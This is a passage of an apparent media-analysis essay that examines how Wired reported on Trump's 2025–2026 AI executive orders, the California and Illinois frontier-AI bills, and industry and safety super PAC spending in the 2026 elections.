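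A president cannot cancel a state law. Preemption normally requires an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 therefore directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and told agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal grants from states that kept laws the administration disliked. States could still keep their laws, but they risked legal costs and the loss of those grants.

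Trump's own party was split over this order. Populists in his movement sent the White House two alternative drafts that week but failed to change the outcome, Axios reported. The split makes it hard to treat Republican AI policy as simply what accelerationists want, though this order gave them most of what they wanted.

The December order strengthens the argument in Wired's October 2024 article. With Biden's order gone, state laws were the main binding rules on AI companies in America, and the federal government was trying to remove those too.

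### The June 2026 order

Then the administration partly changed course. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited access to selected partners. Officials began discussing a formal government review of new models before release. According to The Week's *AI: The White House’s policy pivot*, Mythos had "spooked the national security apparatus", other countries were writing their own rules, and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had argued for a hands-off policy, had lost his post as Trump's AI czar in March.

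Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, but it was not adopted. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary by Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the White House planned to sign an order on 21 May with technology executives in attendance, but withdrew it at the last minute after some of them objected. Trump signed a milder version on 2 June, which gave the government access to new models for 30 days instead of the 90 in a leaked draft.

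| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' obligation | Compulsory reporting | Voluntary access |
| Which models | Those above a set amount of training computation | Those above a threshold of hacking ability, set by classified tests |
| What the government gets | Information on training, security and safety tests | Use of the model itself |
| When | During development and after testing | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners |

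Commentators disagreed about how much Trump's new AI executive order had changed. Cameron (2026) wrote that it drastically shifted the administration's stance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also called it a "marked change", but noted that it expressly rejects mandatory licensing. Mehta and Williams concluded that accelerationists were still in charge. Their strongest evidence is that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies.

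On the text alone, Mehta and Williams have the better argument, but events in July made the "voluntary" label look doubtful. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people familiar with the matter who said the government had begun deciding which companies could use the latest models. OpenAI had restricted its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. A White House official denied that the government approves private releases. If CNBC's sources were right, Trump's officials were exercising a power that Biden had not claimed in his order.

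The administration still preferred to describe its policy as cooperation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that when the White House released another order and an agreement with AI companies on 29 September, Vice President JD Vance praised working with the industry rather than regulating it.

These events complicate Geller's second and fourth predictions. The compulsory reports did disappear, but by the summer of 2026 officials could examine some models directly, and they may learn more that way than from a company's own summary of its tests. "Dangerous AI" did arrive under Trump, in the sense that Mythos could break into widely used software, but it would be a stretch to blame the order's cancellation for that. Biden's rule would have required Anthropic to report its test results but would not have stopped it from building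 the model. Geller's third prediction is unaffected, because the June order is about cybersecurity and restores none of the work on discrimination or misinformation.

### Was Wired harder on Trump?

Wired's language was more alarmed about Trump than about Biden. It called Biden's blueprint toothless, but warned in a headline that a Trump victory could "unleash" something dangerous. That headline appeared in the last weeks of a campaign for which the magazine had built a new politics desk, and a conservative reader could fairly suspect that Wired favored one candidate.

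The presidents' policies account for much of the difference in coverage. Johnson faulted Biden for asking too little of large companies, and Geller warned that Trump would ask even less. Both judged a president by whether he would restrain those companies and protect people from discrimination, much as Johnson had judged the draft AI Act. Wired also mocked the Biden White House's civil-rights document in the week it came out, when rights groups were welcoming it, which a magazine that simply favoured Democrats would have had little reason to do.

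Wired's treatment of voluntary measures is harder to explain by policy alone. In 2022, Wired mainly criticized a Biden document for lacking legal force. Two years later, when Trump was threatening to withdraw NIST's standards, which were also voluntary, Wired counted them among the protections Americans stood to lose. The two positions are compatible, since advice can be worth keeping even when nobody has to follow it, but Wired was more ready to see its value once Trump was attacking it.

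## How Wired reported SB 1047, later state bills and AI lobbying

Companies and safety advocates also fought over the state laws that Trump's December 2025 order targeted, first with lobbyists and then with election money. Wired reported closely on an Illinois liability bill and on a super PAC funded by some of the industry's richest people. Its coverage of SB 1047, the California bill that started much of this fight, is far harder to trace.

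### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator from San Francisco who wrote the bill, had in mind cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, and automated crime, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office. If a developer broke the rules and such a harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued.

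SB 1047 was the closest safety advocates had come to getting their own bill signed into law. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and Anthropic decided after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed it, and Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists Google and Meta among the companies that lobbied against it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed it. In Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), she thanks the governor for letting small entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", dominate. But the bill was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, and very few small entrepreneurs spend that much. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, lists provisions that opponents had misdescribed, including the range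 of developers covered.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for two main reasons. Fortune (2024) reported his objection that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. He asked for a law about AI that makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reported that he also thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

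These reasons support different conclusions. If small models are dangerous too, the law should cover them as well, which would have annoyed the bill's opponents even more. His first reason, which resembles Arthur Mensch's objection to the AI Act's rules for foundation models, applies well to hiring software. It applies less well to biological weapons, because a model that mostly suggests recipes might still be able to help someone make a weapon.

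Searches for Wired's reporting on SB 1047 turn up a great deal of coverage from other outlets but none from Wired. The magazine may still have covered the bill, since a search can easily miss articles behind a paywall. But the search results don't show whom Wired quoted on the bill, or whether it took safety advocates more seriously than it had at the time of the Bletchley Park summit.

Maxwell Zeff covered SB 1047 for TechCrunch before he joined Wired. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* (Zeff, 2025), a TechCrunch interview, he recalls Silicon Valley's "fierce campaign" against the bill and a "Veto Party" at a house where AI programmers lived and worked.

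Wiener was by then promoting a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it omits the compulsory audits in SB 1047. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying it would prefer federal rules but that AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". Meta called the law a positive step, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

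### A shield for the worst cases

Zeff reported for Wired on 9 April 2026 that OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would protect AI developers from lawsuits over the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. The Illinois bill also used the term "critical harm", and its threshold for a frontier model was nearly the same as California's.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 3444, Illinois |
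|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train | More than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million in computing costs |
| Critical harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, from weapons, cyberattacks or an AI's own crimes | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
| What the developer must do | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit, reasonable care | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report |
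| After a critical harm | The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules | No liability, unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly |

Wired judged that the bill would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to PPC Land, a trade news site that went through the text. The definition of critical harm included a model acting by itself in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer could sometimes skip the safety protocol, depending on what dangers it could reasonably foresee. It could also qualify in other ways, such as by adopting the European Union's safety requirements, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Challenges OpenAI-Backed Illinois Bill to Limit AI Liability*.

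OpenAI defended the bill as a step towards consistent rules across the states. Consistency would help a company that trains one model for the whole country, since it can't easily build a separate version for each state. But the rules would be just as consistent if every state held developers responsible for negligence, so the need for consistency doesn't determine how much liability the laws should impose.

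SB 3444 would mainly have changed liability for negligence. If a model had helped someone release a pathogen that killed 200 people, and the developer had been careless but not reckless, publishing the required documents would have protected the developer from the families' lawsuits. If the pathogen had killed ten people, the harm would have fallen below the bill's threshold and the families could have sued as usual. A supporter could argue that no company can insure itself against a disaster of unlimited size. Congress accepted a version of that argument for nuclear power in 1957, but it also made reactor operators carry insurance so that victims would be paid. The reported conditions for SB 3444 include no similar requirement. The big developers would also have met the main condition easily, because California already required them to publish safety documents.

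### "Mass deaths" and "extreme"

Wired's headline phrase "mass deaths" is fair, because the bill itself used the figure of a hundred deaths and its protection began only at that scale. But a reader who saw only the headline could think OpenAI wanted immunity whatever it did, when the shield had conditions and did not cover recklessness. Fortune (2026) was blunter a week later, writing that developers "would not be liable" for such deaths without giving the conditions in the same passage.

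Wired's follow-up, "Anthropic Opposes the Extreme AI Liability Bill That OpenAI Backed", is easier to fault, because "extreme" was the magazine's own word and took a side in the companies' dispute. The story was a scoop, though, and Fortune credited Wired with reporting Anthropic's position first. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That goes too far, because developers would still have been liable for reckless conduct and for smaller harms. But the bill would have protected Anthropic too, which makes its opposition more persuasive than a rival's complaint would normally be. Anthropic was also lobbying legislators to change or defeat the bill.

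This reporting differs from Wired's earlier coverage of the AI Act. Meaker had dismissed comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons with one adjective. Zeff wrote about a bill that mentioned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A disaster on that scale was the subject of his story, and he didn't need to take a side on how likely it was. OpenAI had little reason to want protection from the lawsuits if it thought the danger too remote to matter.

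In July 2026, Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits of frontier developers, as CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs* discusses. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits every year, starting in 2028. Outside audits were also one of the main duties in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

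### Who pays for Leading the Future

Some people in the industry had meanwhile decided to try to change who was elected. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Shakeel Hashim wrote at the time that its purpose was to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation", and repeated the description in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been the spokesman for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that many members of Congress feared.

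Wired printed in full OpenAI's denial that it has anything to do with the super PAC, but it also published some of the best evidence for doubting that denial. In February 2026 Brockman told Zeff that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission, which is odd given that he says he made them in a personal capacity. Zeff also reported, from another interview, that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had "helped set up" the super PAC. Lehane said he was no longer involved in its daily work and had given it no feedback since it began.

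Obsolete, a newsletter by a critic of the AI companies, builds much of its case on these Wired interviews. It argues that OpenAI's leaders want to kill regulation while keeping their own employees from feeling responsible, and it quotes a Washington policy strategist who says congressional offices routinely treat the super PAC's wishes as OpenAI's. The strategist's claim is hearsay, but it fits what Brockman and Lehane said themselves. The super PAC's spokesman told Transformer, for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, that the group had never received money from OpenAI and that Vlasto and Zac Moffat made all its decisions. Both accounts can be true, because a company's president can finance a group that the company's lobbyist helped create without the company paying for it or running it.

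None of this coverage flattered OpenAI, which has a content deal with Wired's owner. The coverage shows no clear sign that the deal made Wired gentler.

### Five thousand dollars a video

In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz, who writes about influencers and politics, reported in Wired that Build American AI, the non-profit sister organisation of Leading the Future, was paying for social media videos about the threat from Chinese AI. She got the story when somebody tried to recruit her. Marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress as a risk to Americans' safety and well-being.

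The story mattered because viewers could not tell who was paying. An argument about competition with China may be right, and accelerationists often make it openly, but when a lifestyle influencer seems to make it unprompted, it looks like evidence of public opinion. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, adds that the agencies sought out "left-of-center" influencers. Its title goes further than Wired's reporting, which had included OpenAI's statement that it gave the network no money. The known donations came from individuals such as Brockman.

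Safety groups also pay for influencer videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described some of them in April, a few weeks before Lorenz's article. The groups were then finding new allies among labour unions and populists in both parties, who do not always share the movement's worst fears. Lorenz's article covered only the industry's videos, but viewers would want to know who paid for the safety groups' videos just as much as for the ones about China.

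### The Bores race

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member with a graduate degree in computer science. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI companies to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. Wired named Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale among the backers of the campaign against him, according to AI Directory's summary of the coverage. The coverage showed very rich men punishing a legislator for a modest law, which was accurate but incomplete.

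By the June primary, however, super PACs on the safety side had spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives about $13 million for Public First, the main safety network, and an Intercept analysis reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives $21.3 million for Public First and Leading the Future together. These figures are consistent with Fortune's if Fortune also counted about $6 million from other safety groups. On any of these counts, the safety side spent considerably more on the race than the industry did.

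Bores lost anyway, to Micah Lasher, the retiring congressman's chosen successor. On election night, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. His remark was effective but a little unfair, since OpenAI denies paying for one side and Anthropic's part in the other was less direct than most people thought.

Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the safety network. Much of the press took this for election money until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed a restriction against that use, which neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned. The restriction matters less than it sounds, because $20 million for advocacy frees other donors' money for campaigns. It does mean both companies could truthfully say they had not paid for the advertisements, while people in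 Washington still treated the two networks as theirs.

### Did Wired look at both sides' money?

Wired looked much harder at the industry's money than at Anthropic's. The Wired stories that other journalists and campaigners have built on all concern Leading the Future: Zeff's interviews with Brockman and Lehane, Lorenz's account of the influencers, and the reporting on Bores. The most revealing report on Anthropic's money came from Transformer, a specialist newsletter.

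At first, including when Lorenz's story appeared in May, there were good reasons to focus on the industry. Leading the Future had started earlier and had more money, and it was trying to defeat people because they had written laws. There was also more for an investigative reporter to uncover. The Intercept reported in October that the group had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

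Wired's account of the funding became harder to defend over the summer. By late June, Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station using federal filings, or more than $100 million according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). That same month, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Leading the Future reported no new donations in the following quarter. By mid-October, in Hashim and Irwin's view, safety groups rather than accelerationists had become the major funding force. A reader who relied only on Wired's big stories would have had a picture about six months out of date.

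The November results then made the industry's money look less formidable. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voters' anger over data centres had helped some Democrats. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) reported that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning.

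White's $250 million total is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Crypto groups accounted for $170 million of it, according to her later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), and they also suffered the most expensive defeat, in Ohio's Senate race. The Intercept found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank. Republicans did badly across the country, so many of the candidates it supported might have lost whether or not it backed them. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", though its own network had spent $13 million supporting Bores, who lost five months earlier.
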